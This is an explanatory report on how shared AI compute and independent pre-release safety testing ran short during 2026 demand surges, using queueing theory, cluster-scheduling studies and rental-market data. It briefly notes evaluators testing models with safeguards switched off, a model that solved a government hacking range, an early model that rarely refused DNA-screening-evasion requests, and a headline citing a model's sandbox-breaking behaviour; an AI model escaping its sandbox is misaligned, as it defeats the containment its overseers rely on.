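# Shortages of shared AI compute and safety testing during demand surges

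## What are the shared resources, and when do they count as short?

Companies that build large AI models depend on two resources that they mostly share with their rivals. The first is compute, the processing capacity they use to train, run and test their models, which is mostly specialised chips in data centres. The second is outside testing, in which independent evaluators examine a model or its safeguards before the developer decides whether to release or use it. The supply of both changes slowly, but demand can jump from one week to the next. During a demand surge, when requests far exceed their usual rate for a short period, some users may get nothing in time, even if capacity over the whole year would have been enough for everyone.

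On November 9, 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The next day, Google made its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks.

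These launches relied on a small number of testers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's model before release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* identifies four outside evaluators in OpenAI's system card: AISI and Irregular on hacking, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research on biology. AISI therefore had two developers' models to test ahead of releases eight days apart. Google takes part in a voluntary pre-release testing process with the US authorities, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*.

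Anthropic and OpenAI both got their outside tests, so this case shows shared dependence but does not, on its own, show a shortage. The schedule was still tight. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its staff got access on October 26, delivered first findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and submitted a final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The testing window, the time between an evaluator's first access and the developer's decision, was about three weeks at most.

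### Compute

The basic unit of compute is the AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a chip built for similar arithmetic, such as Google's TPU. One chip is of little use for the largest models, so operators connect thousands of them with fast networking into a cluster that can work on a single job. A count of chips can therefore be misleading, because ten small clusters in ten cities are a poor substitute for one big cluster for training a large model.

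Many developers rent at least part of their compute from cloud companies, under contracts that differ mainly in who bears the risk of a shortage. Under a reserved contract, the customer commits to pay for a set amount of capacity over a set term, often a year or more, and the provider commits to have it ready. An on-demand customer pays by the hour without any commitment and gets chips only if some are available. Under a spot contract, the provider sells its idle capacity at a discount and can take it back, sometimes with only minutes of warning.

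When demand is low, the type of contract may make little difference to a user. During a surge, the provider reclaims spot capacity and on-demand requests start to fail, while reserved customers keep what they have. A developer that runs its safety tests on spot capacity can therefore count on running them only when demand is low. Customers who reserve capacity pay for idle hours, which nobody else can use unless the contract lets the provider lend them out.

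Developers use compute to train models and to serve them (run the finished models for users). Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch*, a Scientific American interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim. Heim notes that training runs continuously, whereas serving peaks when people are awake. The compute needed for serving also grows with the number of users and how heavily each uses the model, so ten times as many users, each using the model ten times as much, need close to a hundred times the compute.

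Heim would rather divide compute into research and serving, because developers also spend much of it trying out ideas. He cites recent reports that put the research share at about 60 percent. That share matters in a surge because an operator can usually save a research job and resume it later, while a user who wants an answer now won't wait until night. Safety testing fits neither pattern well. Like serving, it consists largely of running a model, but the sessions are long and the deadline is a release date.

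### Outside testing

A test needs skilled staff, access to the model, compute and secure facilities at the same time. Access means more than an ordinary account. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI asked developers for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular technical discussions with their teams. Security matters because evaluators handle unreleased models and knowledge of how to misuse them. AISI split its staff into groups that saw only the information they needed, and gave each developer and each test a code name.

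None of these inputs can replace another, so the scarcest one sets the limit. Suppose that in a given month an evaluator has staff for five tests, compute for six, secure machines for four and access to two models. It can run only two tests, and hiring more people would not change that. The evaluator's capacity is min(S, A, C, F), where S, A, C and F are the numbers of tests that its staff, access, compute and facilities would each support.

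Access is the input that evaluators control least. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers describe sharing a single connection to a model with other testers under a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time. A real test shows how much work such a cap could slow. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure hacking ability, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it with the cyber safeguards off. AISI made twelve attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

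Twelve runs of that length would take less than a day side by side, but nearly eight days one after another, as a tight cap could require. The whole batch costs about $2,000 at the median price, so slow access would be a bigger obstacle than cost for a test like this one. Cost could matter more for other tests. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

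The pool of testers for any one risk is also smaller than the total number of testers, because a specialist in network intrusion cannot stand in for a virologist. Even two evaluators in the same field are imperfect substitutes. Mowshowitz points out that Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. A developer that drops one of two such evaluators to save time may miss a conflicting result.

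How long a window an evaluator needs depends on the depth of the test. AISI described three tiers:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests, in which staff work by hand to draw out a model's abilities, take one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests, with full teams of experts attacking the model and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks.

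Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. That is only enough time for the light tier on AISI's scale, which AISI warned has low accuracy and low confidence. A shortage can therefore mean a shallower test, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a refused test. Short tests can still be useful. For example, SecureBio's first findings, after four days, included a serious gap in the model's refusals.

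### Lasting shortages and surge shortfalls

Compute or testing can be short in two ways, which need different remedies. In a lasting shortage, average demand exceeds capacity, and the backlog grows until someone adds capacity or users stop making requests. In a surge shortfall, capacity is enough for average demand but too small in a particular week.

Unused expert time and chip time cannot be stored for later, so an evaluator can run short during a surge even if it has spare capacity over the year. For example, an evaluator that can finish one test a week and receives 40 requests a year has a utilisation (the share of available capacity in use) of 77 percent, which leaves twelve idle weeks. If four of those requests arrive on the same Monday, each from a developer that will decide on release in two weeks, the evaluator can finish only two in time. The other two developers must delay or go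 ahead without a result.

Requests for compute can be refused in busy weeks during either a lasting shortage or a temporary surge, but only a surge leaves spare capacity in quiet weeks. For advanced chips, the evidence points to a lasting shortage. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in March that they had asked every specialised AI cloud they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken. They expected the most sought-after production lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, based on models from their own research firm, SemiAnalysis. Demand also surged at times, and Anthropic tightened its usage limits, particularly at peak hours.

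The cause of short windows in outside testing is less clear. Either kind of shortage could explain them, but so could developers in a hurry, who would give testers little time however many testers there were. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited access both result from developers granting access voluntarily. We would need to know how busy testers are between launches, but the Axios account gives no figures for this. Average demand is probably rising, as *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators.

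### Individual and common shocks

Whether sharing a resource helps in a surge depends on what caused the surge. Sharing can help with an individual shock, which is an unexpected need that hits one user while others have capacity to spare. SecureBio faced one while testing GPT-6.2 Astra. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused every request, and SecureBio had to retest within the same window. If the retest had needed more people, another evaluator with a free week could in principle have supplied them.

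A common shock hits most users at the same time, so there is little spare capacity to borrow. In a made-up example, ten developers share testers who can handle two urgent requests a week, and each developer has a 10 percent chance of making a request in any given week. If the requests are independent, three or more arrive in about 7 percent of weeks, and usually only one of them goes unmet that week. If a single event triggers all ten requests, eight go unmet in 10 percent of weeks. Average demand is one request a week in both cases, but the average number of requests not met that week is more than nine times higher under the common shock.

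Several things push AI demand towards the second pattern, most visibly rival launches. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making its previous frontier model widely available, as Hindustan Times reported in *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. When several companies release that often, some launches will overlap even if nobody plans it. Competition may add to the bunching, though this is hard to show from launch dates alone. Legal deadlines have a more mechanical effect, because a law that requires a test or safety report from a certain date gives every developer it covers the same due date.

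Incidents can have the same effect, because when a weakness is found in one model, others may need to be checked for it. Test results can too. After AISI published its Zero Energy findings in December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reported. Organisations that follow this advice will look for security specialists at about the same time, and some of those specialists could also test AI models.

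New models also attract users, which raises demand for compute to serve them. Chiam and colleagues estimated that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, largely through its coding tool, and would have added more with more compute. A successful launch can therefore use chips that the developer might otherwise have lent to evaluators of its next model.

### Lead times

Shortages matter largely because suppliers cannot respond within weeks. Lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, is years for advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, and must build more before it can install equipment. In March 2026, they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years, despite its plans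 to spend up to $56 billion that year.

Taking capacity from someone else is quicker. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5 percent of the year's smartphone wafers on TSMC's scarcest production lines to AI would yield roughly 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were also available. Even this takes a production cycle of months, so it cannot help a developer that needs chips next week.

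Data centres and power supplies also take a long time to build. A common rule of thumb is one to three years for a large new site. A grid connection in a crowded region can take longer, although fitting out an existing building can be much faster. Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid but requires gas turbines, and Heim says that turbine makers are reluctant to multiply their output after a decade without growth. Chipmakers have a similar reason for caution, since a factory without enough customers can ruin its owner.

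AISI's own history is the best indication of how long it takes to build a team of trained evaluators. It began hiring its team in November 2023, and in roughly its first year it published results on four language models and carried out several pre-release tests. AISI had government backing, so a new private evaluator would probably need longer. Test facilities also take time. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its new test network, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. By comparison, SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before the model's release. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra got in on its first try. Part of any new testing capacity will therefore go to replacing tests that have become too easy.

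## Why do waits grow so sharply when requests arrive together?

Capacity takes months or years to add, so requests that exceed it during a surge usually have to wait. Queueing theory is the branch of mathematics that predicts how long those waits will be. Engineers developed it for telephone exchanges, and operators of call centres, hospitals and computer clusters now use it too.

Three numbers describe a simple queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of requests that arrive per week. The number of servers is s, where a server is anything that handles one request at a time, such as a testing team. The service time, τ, is the average number of weeks a server spends on one request.

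The load, a = λτ, is the arrival rate times the service time. It is the number of servers that would be busy on average if there were enough for every request. The utilisation, ρ = a/s, is the load divided by the number of servers. If ρ is above 1, the shortage lasts. If ρ is below 1, the servers can keep up on average, and requests wait only because arrivals and service times are irregular.

### Random arrivals

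The standard formula for waiting is Erlang C, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company. It assumes that requests arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, that service times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and that everyone waits in a single line for as long as it takes. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the formula for the probability P that a new request has to wait. Slightly rearranged, it is:

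P = G / (F + G)

F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(s−1)/(s−1)!

G = a^s / (s! × (1 − ρ))

F adds up the relative likelihoods of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to s − 1 servers busy, which are all the situations in which a new request can start at once. G is the relative likelihood that every server is busy. As utilisation approaches 100 percent, 1 − ρ approaches zero, G becomes much larger than F, and almost every request has to wait. The mean wait W, which counts requests that start at once as a wait of zero, is:

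W = P / (s/τ − λ)

The bottom of this fraction is the spare capacity, which is the number of requests the servers can handle per week minus the number that arrive. A backlog clears only at this rate, so waits grow steeply as spare capacity runs out.

Suppose four testing teams share one queue and a test takes four weeks on average. Together they can finish one test a week, or 52 a year.

| Utilisation | Requests per year | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
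|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 17% | 0.35 weeks |
| 80% | 42 | 60% | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 47 | 79% | 8 weeks |
| 95% | 49 | 89% | 18 weeks |

About eight more requests a year are enough to raise utilisation from 80 to 95 percent and add 15 weeks to the average wait. Individual waits also vary widely. At 80 percent utilisation, four in ten developers start immediately, while about a quarter wait more than four weeks.

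The single queue already shortens waits. If each team had its own queue and its own share of the requests, the mean wait at 80 percent utilisation would be 16 weeks instead of three. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain that with separate queues, one server (here, a team) can sit idle while requests wait for another.

Waits are even shorter in bigger pools, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) gives the example of a call centre with 50 agents who are busy 96 percent of the time. Callers wait about a third of the length of a call on average, whereas developers in the four-team example wait more than four times the length of a test when the teams are busy 95 percent of the time. External testing relies on small pools of specialists, so it is closer to the four-team example.

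Erlang C has no term for how irregular the arrivals are. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that does have one, for a queue with a single server:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × τ

The first term rises with utilisation, from 1 at 50 percent to 4 at 80 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The middle term measures variability in arrivals and service times. In this term, c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap. It is 0 for evenly spaced arrivals, 1 for independent random ones, and above 1 when arrivals bunch together. c_s is the same ratio for service times. The last term is the average service time, so if tests take twice as long at the same utilisation, waits double.

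If one team takes exactly four weeks per test and is busy 80 percent of the time, the mean wait is about 8 weeks when requests arrive independently and at random. If requests bunch enough to raise c_a to 2, the estimated mean wait rises to 32 weeks, even though the team runs the same number of tests per year.

### Arrivals in waves

Rival launches can break the assumption that requests arrive independently. Suppose that two teams each take exactly three weeks to test a model, and that five developers each submit one on the same day. The teams start two models immediately, two more after three weeks, and the last after six. The waits are 0, 0, 3, 3 and 6 weeks, or 2.4 weeks on average.

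If four such waves arrive each year, evenly spaced, the teams do 60 team-weeks of work out of an available 104, so they are busy only 58 percent of the time. The mean wait would be about 0.8 weeks if the same 20 models arrived independently at random, and zero if one arrived every 2.6 weeks.

Kingman's variability term accounts for most of this effect. Of every five gaps between arrivals, four are zero and one is 13 weeks, so c_a is exactly 2. A common extension to several servers multiplies the Erlang C wait by the variability term, which gives 3 weeks here. This is above the true wait of 2.4 weeks because the approximation treats the gaps as independent, so a new wave can arrive before the last one has cleared. That never happens with evenly spaced waves. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues list arrivals that vary more than the standard model allows among their field's emerging research topics,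 so the theory is less settled here than for independent arrivals.

When developers have release deadlines, these waits lead to missed tests. If every developer releases its model four weeks after submitting it, the teams finish only two of the five tests. Two other models each get one week of a three-week test, and the last isn't tested at all. Finishing all five tests in time would take five teams, each busy only 23 percent of the year. Whether that much idle time is worth paying for depends on how much harm an untested release could do.

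### Users who leave the queue

Erlang C assumes that everyone waits as long as necessary, but callers hang up, and developers can release a model without an outside test. Erlang A, an extension introduced by Conny Palm, adds a fourth number, θ, the rate at which a waiting user gives up. The average patience is 1/θ. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn show that the share of users who leave equals θ times the mean wait, including the time spent in the queue by users who gave up.

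The queue gets much shorter when even a few people give up waiting. In the call centre with 50 agents, the mean wait is 20.8 seconds if nobody hangs up. If callers have an average patience of two minutes, 3.1 percent of them hang up and the mean wait drops to 3.7 seconds. Removing 3.1 percent of calls at random would only reduce the mean wait from 20.8 to 8.8 seconds. Callers who hang up have a bigger effect because they leave when the queue is long.

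The same effect can make a shortage of testers look mild. Suppose the teams in the four-team example receive enough requests to keep them busy 95 percent of the time if no developer leaves the queue. The mean wait is then 18 weeks. If developers are willing to wait only four weeks on average, the mean wait falls to about five days and the teams are busy 78 percent of the time, but about nine of the year's 49 models are released without the test. Even if requests rose to 50 percent above capacity, the mean wait would be only a week and a half, while 37 percent of the models would go untested. A short queue therefore doesn't rule out a lasting shortage.

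An evaluator's records can also understate a shortage. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn warn that measuring waits only among customers who get served gives an "unjustly optimistic" result. In the wave example with a four-week deadline, the two fully tested models didn't wait, so the average wait by that measure is zero. Utilisation can also wrongly suggest that the evaluator has enough capacity. If the teams stop work when the developers release their models, they are busy for only four of every 13 weeks, or 31 percent of the time.

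Mandelbaum and Zeltyn would choose the share of customers who leave if they had to pick a single number. For outside testing, this would be the share of models that developers wanted tested but released without a completed test. That number would still leave out developers who never asked for a test because they expected a refusal. Releasing an untested model also puts largely other people at risk, whereas a caller who hangs up mostly harms himself.

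### Where testing departs from the formulas

Real service times don't follow the pattern that Erlang's formulas assume. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn checked Erlang A against a year of hourly records from an Israeli bank's call centre and found that neither service times nor callers' patience had the assumed distribution. The model was still useful for predicting how long callers waited and how many hung up. Any such model for AI testing will be much harder to check, because a call centre can handle more requests in a day than outside evaluators get in a year.

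A bigger difference is that evaluators can cut a test short. In the wave example, the two teams have eight team-weeks before the four-week deadline. Instead of finishing two tests, they could spend 1.6 team-weeks on each of the five models. Every model would be tested, but each would get only about half of the planned work. The better choice depends on how early in a test problems turn up. SecureBio quickly found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, which favours spreading the work, but some weaknesses may show up only near the end of a long test. If evaluators spread the work, waiting times will show little sign of the surge.

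The basic formulas also leave out retests, such as SecureBio's second test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose one in four tests in the four-team example leads to a retest that takes half as long. The average work per model then rises from 4 to 4.5 weeks, utilisation rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the mean wait rises from three weeks to about nine.

The formulas describe long-run averages. At 95 percent utilisation, a queue that starts out empty would take years to build up to the 18-week average, and the numbers of developers and testers would change in the meantime, so the 18 weeks is not a forecast. The more reliable lesson is that a small, nearly full pool has little protection against a few extra requests.

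### Why large compute jobs wait while chips are free

For jobs that need one chip each, a cluster behaves much like a team of testers with a single queue. Large training jobs are different because their chips exchange results throughout the run, so all of them have to start together. Engineers call this gang scheduling. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler built by the Chinese company ZTE that keeps the whole job in the queue if any of the required capacity is missing.

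These large jobs are few, but they use most of the capacity. Zeng and colleagues write that in clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, over 90 percent of jobs use fewer than eight GPUs and account for less than a tenth of GPU time, while jobs that use 256 or more take over half. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models, where jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 percent of jobs but used 73.3 percent of GPU time.

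Small jobs tend to leave free chips scattered across many machines, which engineers call fragmentation. For example, if ten machines have eight chips each and two are free on every machine, the cluster has 20 free chips, but no single machine has room for a job that needs eight. The job could run across several machines, but links between machines are slower than links within one, so the chips would spend more time waiting for data.

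The classic evidence on fragmentation is *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019), which covers 96,260 jobs that ran on a shared Microsoft cluster with thousands of GPUs over 75 days in late 2017. The study combined the scheduler's logs with each job's output and minute-by-minute hardware readings. For jobs that used at least two GPUs and ran for at least a minute, it separated fair-share delay, which occurred when a job's group had used up its GPU quota, from fragmentation delay, which occurred when the group had quota left but the scheduler couldn't find enough GPUs close together.

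Fragmentation accounted for around 80 percent of total waiting time. It caused 59 percent of the delays for jobs with two to four GPUs, 74 percent for those with five to eight, and 98 percent for larger ones. When two thirds of the cluster's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5 percent of its machines were empty, and those were spread across different parts of the network.

To keep waits down, Microsoft's scheduler stopped looking for GPUs close together after a fixed number of failed attempts. But jobs spread over more machines used their GPUs less. Jobs with 16 GPUs kept them 44 percent busy on average when they ran on two machines, but only 29 percent busy when they ran on eight. Most jobs in this study were much smaller than today's training runs, and many waited only minutes, so the percentages may not apply to a modern cluster. The underlying problem remains, because jobs still need many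 connected chips at once.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) found far longer waits on a Princeton research cluster with 319 GPUs. The study measured the cluster every tenth of a second and analysed ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job with one GPU and two days for a job with several. During this period, the cluster used only 29 percent of its GPUs' computing power.

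The scheduler reserves a whole GPU for each job, and other users can't use it even if the job leaves it almost idle, so the figure doesn't mean that 71 percent of the GPUs were available to people in the queue. Chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for most of the reserved time, so the cluster is a poor guide to how well AI companies use their chips. It does show that long queues can exist while a lot of computing power goes unused.

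### Backfilling

The simplest queue starts jobs strictly in order of arrival, but one large job at the front can then block everyone behind it. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a cluster that ran jobs in order of arrival, where short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes but had a median run time of under 30 minutes. Letting small jobs jump ahead whenever they fit solves that problem, but a steady stream of them can keep a large job waiting indefinitely.

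With backfilling, the scheduler estimates when running jobs will finish and lets a later job use idle chips only if this won't delay the expected start of any job ahead of it (*Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, 2026). Suppose the job at the front needs 64 chips, 40 are free now, and the other 24 will be free in ten hours. A job that needs 30 chips for six hours can run in the meantime, but one that needs them for twelve hours has to wait.

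This only works well if the scheduler knows how long jobs will take. Users at Princeton had to state a run time for each job, and only about 20 percent of their requests were within a factor of two of the actual time. A user who asks for twelve hours but needs six will miss the ten-hour gap in the example. A user who asks for too little risks losing the job partway through, and 34 percent of jobs at Princeton ran into their time limit, although some users planned for this. ZTE's scheduler relies less on such estimates. It lets small jobs use the free chips and interrupts them if the large job has waited too long, which adds some overhead.

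How much backfilling helps depends on the mix of jobs and the order in which the scheduler considers them. At Microsoft, the scheduler often started jobs out of order. For jobs with five or more GPUs, 85 percent of these decisions used idle GPUs without delaying an earlier job. *MARS* (2026) reports that the share of jobs started by backfilling on two supercomputers ranged from under 1 percent to over 70 percent, depending on the ordering rule. In *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, Mamirov (2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs. Backfilling based on predicted run times reached 76 percent utilisation, compared with 45 to 67 percent for simpler rules, but the size of the gain is uncertain because this was a single small simulation.

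Backfilling can't help a small job if the operator has reserved most of the chips for other work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of jobs in 2023 on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 GPUs in total. Jobs that evaluated the quality of models were short and small but waited longest. The laboratory had reserved most of its capacity for pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, and ran evaluations at lower priority on the rest.

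On one of the clusters, evaluation made up 92.9 percent of jobs but used only 0.8 percent of GPU time, while pretraining used 94 percent. In one coding test, the GPUs sat idle for nearly half of the job while other hardware loaded the model and checked its answers. The laboratory's engineers reorganised these steps and finished a batch of evaluations up to 1.8 times faster. They could also have doubled evaluation's share of GPU time by taking less than 1 percent of the total from pretraining.

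## How did AI compute run short in 2026, and how was it rationed?

A user who faces a long queue on one cluster can normally rent chips elsewhere, but this became very difficult in early 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had expected the price to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

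### Spring: the rental market sells out

Demand grew quickly as customers adopted AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, processed 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026).

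Supply fell short partly because memory chips had become so expensive. SemiAnalysis explains that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. On Amazon's spot market, they were competing for Blackwell chips at $14 an hour each. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it knows this market well but has a financial interest in it.

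Short-term rents rose too. The Decoder reported that Ornn, which brokers chip rentals and publishes a price index, put the rent for a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier. Part of this rise was probably a rebound, since rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had dropped to about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, according to Ornn data cited in iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

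Prices can also hide a shortage, because cloud companies usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods. The posted price may be the same whether a cluster is full or half empty, so SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better sign of short-term demand than price.

CoreWeave, one of the largest specialised AI clouds, raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025. It also began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. At the March price for H100s, this change would raise the minimum commitment for 64 chips from about $1.3 million to about $4 million.

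Anthropic's customers also had outages. Its API was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, The Decoder reports, so it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically achieve 99.99 percent, which would be 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The availability figure doesn't distinguish outages caused by a lack of chips from those caused by software faults, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, so its systems were under unusual strain.

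In May, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, a rival that develops the Grok models. The site's mix of chips may have made it a poor fit for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise usage limits and stop slowing down paying subscribers at peak hours. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had insisted on a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, and it kept the right to move the chips to other uses if demand soared, Inc. Russia reports.

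### Autumn: higher rents and DeepSeek's limits

The rental market stayed tight through the summer. In August, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of data-centre power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Customers had therefore already claimed much of the capacity CoreWeave had yet to build.

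Between January and late October, short-term rents rose 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn. The firm's crypto fund has invested in Ornn, as Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* notes, but other sources also report rising prices. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts cost 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reported a record price for a five-year H200 lease in China and described customers as more concerned with securing chips than with locking in a price.

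In November, the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited its chat service. Users could no longer continue conversations left inactive for more than seven days, and a single input could contain only about 40,000 characters. DeepSeek also capped daily use, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026). The company had made no official statement, but on-screen messages gave a lack of computing capacity as the reason. Long conversations take more computing power or memory because the model has to process all the earlier text, or keep the results in memory, before it can reply.

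CNews attributes the limits to a jump in demand. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of October 19 to 25, 801 percent more than the week before. That percentage is a poor guide to total demand because the previous week's volume works out to only 3.7 trillion tokens, about half the 7.2 trillion processed in a week in late July and early August. Compared with that summer week, use of the model grew less than fivefold in almost three months.

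A newly updated model also attracts people who were using other models. Suppose users send 100 trillion tokens a week through a service like OpenRouter, and one model's volume jumps from 4 trillion to 34 trillion after an update. If 25 trillion of the extra 30 trillion tokens come from people who switched, use of that model grows by 750 percent while total demand grows by 5 percent.

The developer of the popular model can still run out of chips, because rivals keep their chips when their users switch. DeepSeek's surge may therefore have been partly an individual shock. It is also unclear how much of the load DeepSeek itself carried, since it publishes its models and other companies can run them.

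### Who bore the rationing

Companies used several methods to divide the capacity they had, and each affected different people.

| Method | Example | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | CoreWeave's increase of over 20% | New customers and those renewing contracts |
| Longer contracts | CoreWeave's three-year terms | Small companies with uncertain needs |
| Usage caps | GitHub, Windsurf, Anthropic, DeepSeek | Heavy users, especially on free or flat-rate plans |
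| Off-peak discounts | Anthropic's double allowance | Users who had to work at peak hours |
| Dropped products | OpenAI's Sora | Sora's users and businesses that had built on it |
| Restricted access | Clouds that stopped renting single machines | The smallest cloud customers |

Older fixed-price contracts protected many customers from higher rents. In August, customers who had signed in the previous two years were paying less than the short-term rate, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Startups without such contracts had fewer options. Some signed with providers that had weak security or infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports. This raised their risk of failures and theft.

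Developers of AI products often tightened usage limits instead of raising subscription prices. The Decoder considers price increases risky while developers are competing for users. The coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March. GitHub announced new caps for its Copilot assistant on April 10, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. For heavy users, a cap works much like a price increase. If a $20 subscription covers half as many tokens as before, someone who uses all of them pays twice as much per token, while a light user may not notice the change.

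In late March, Anthropic also tried to move demand to quieter hours by changing its session limits and temporarily doubling the allowance for off-peak use. This helped people who could leave an agent running overnight but did little for those who needed answers during the working day.

OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. It scheduled the app to close on April 26 but gave businesses that used the Sora API until September.

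Companies also rationed compute internally. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to Hindustan Times.

### The easing of late November

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 per chip to $10–12, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). The cut brought the price for small customers down to roughly what SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google.

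The same SemiAnalysis report said Anthropic had changed its plans for about 50,000 H200s leased from SpaceX. ITHome writes that Anthropic might not renew the lease, while TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* presents the decision not to renew as final. SpaceX was already offering other customers the chips from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate.

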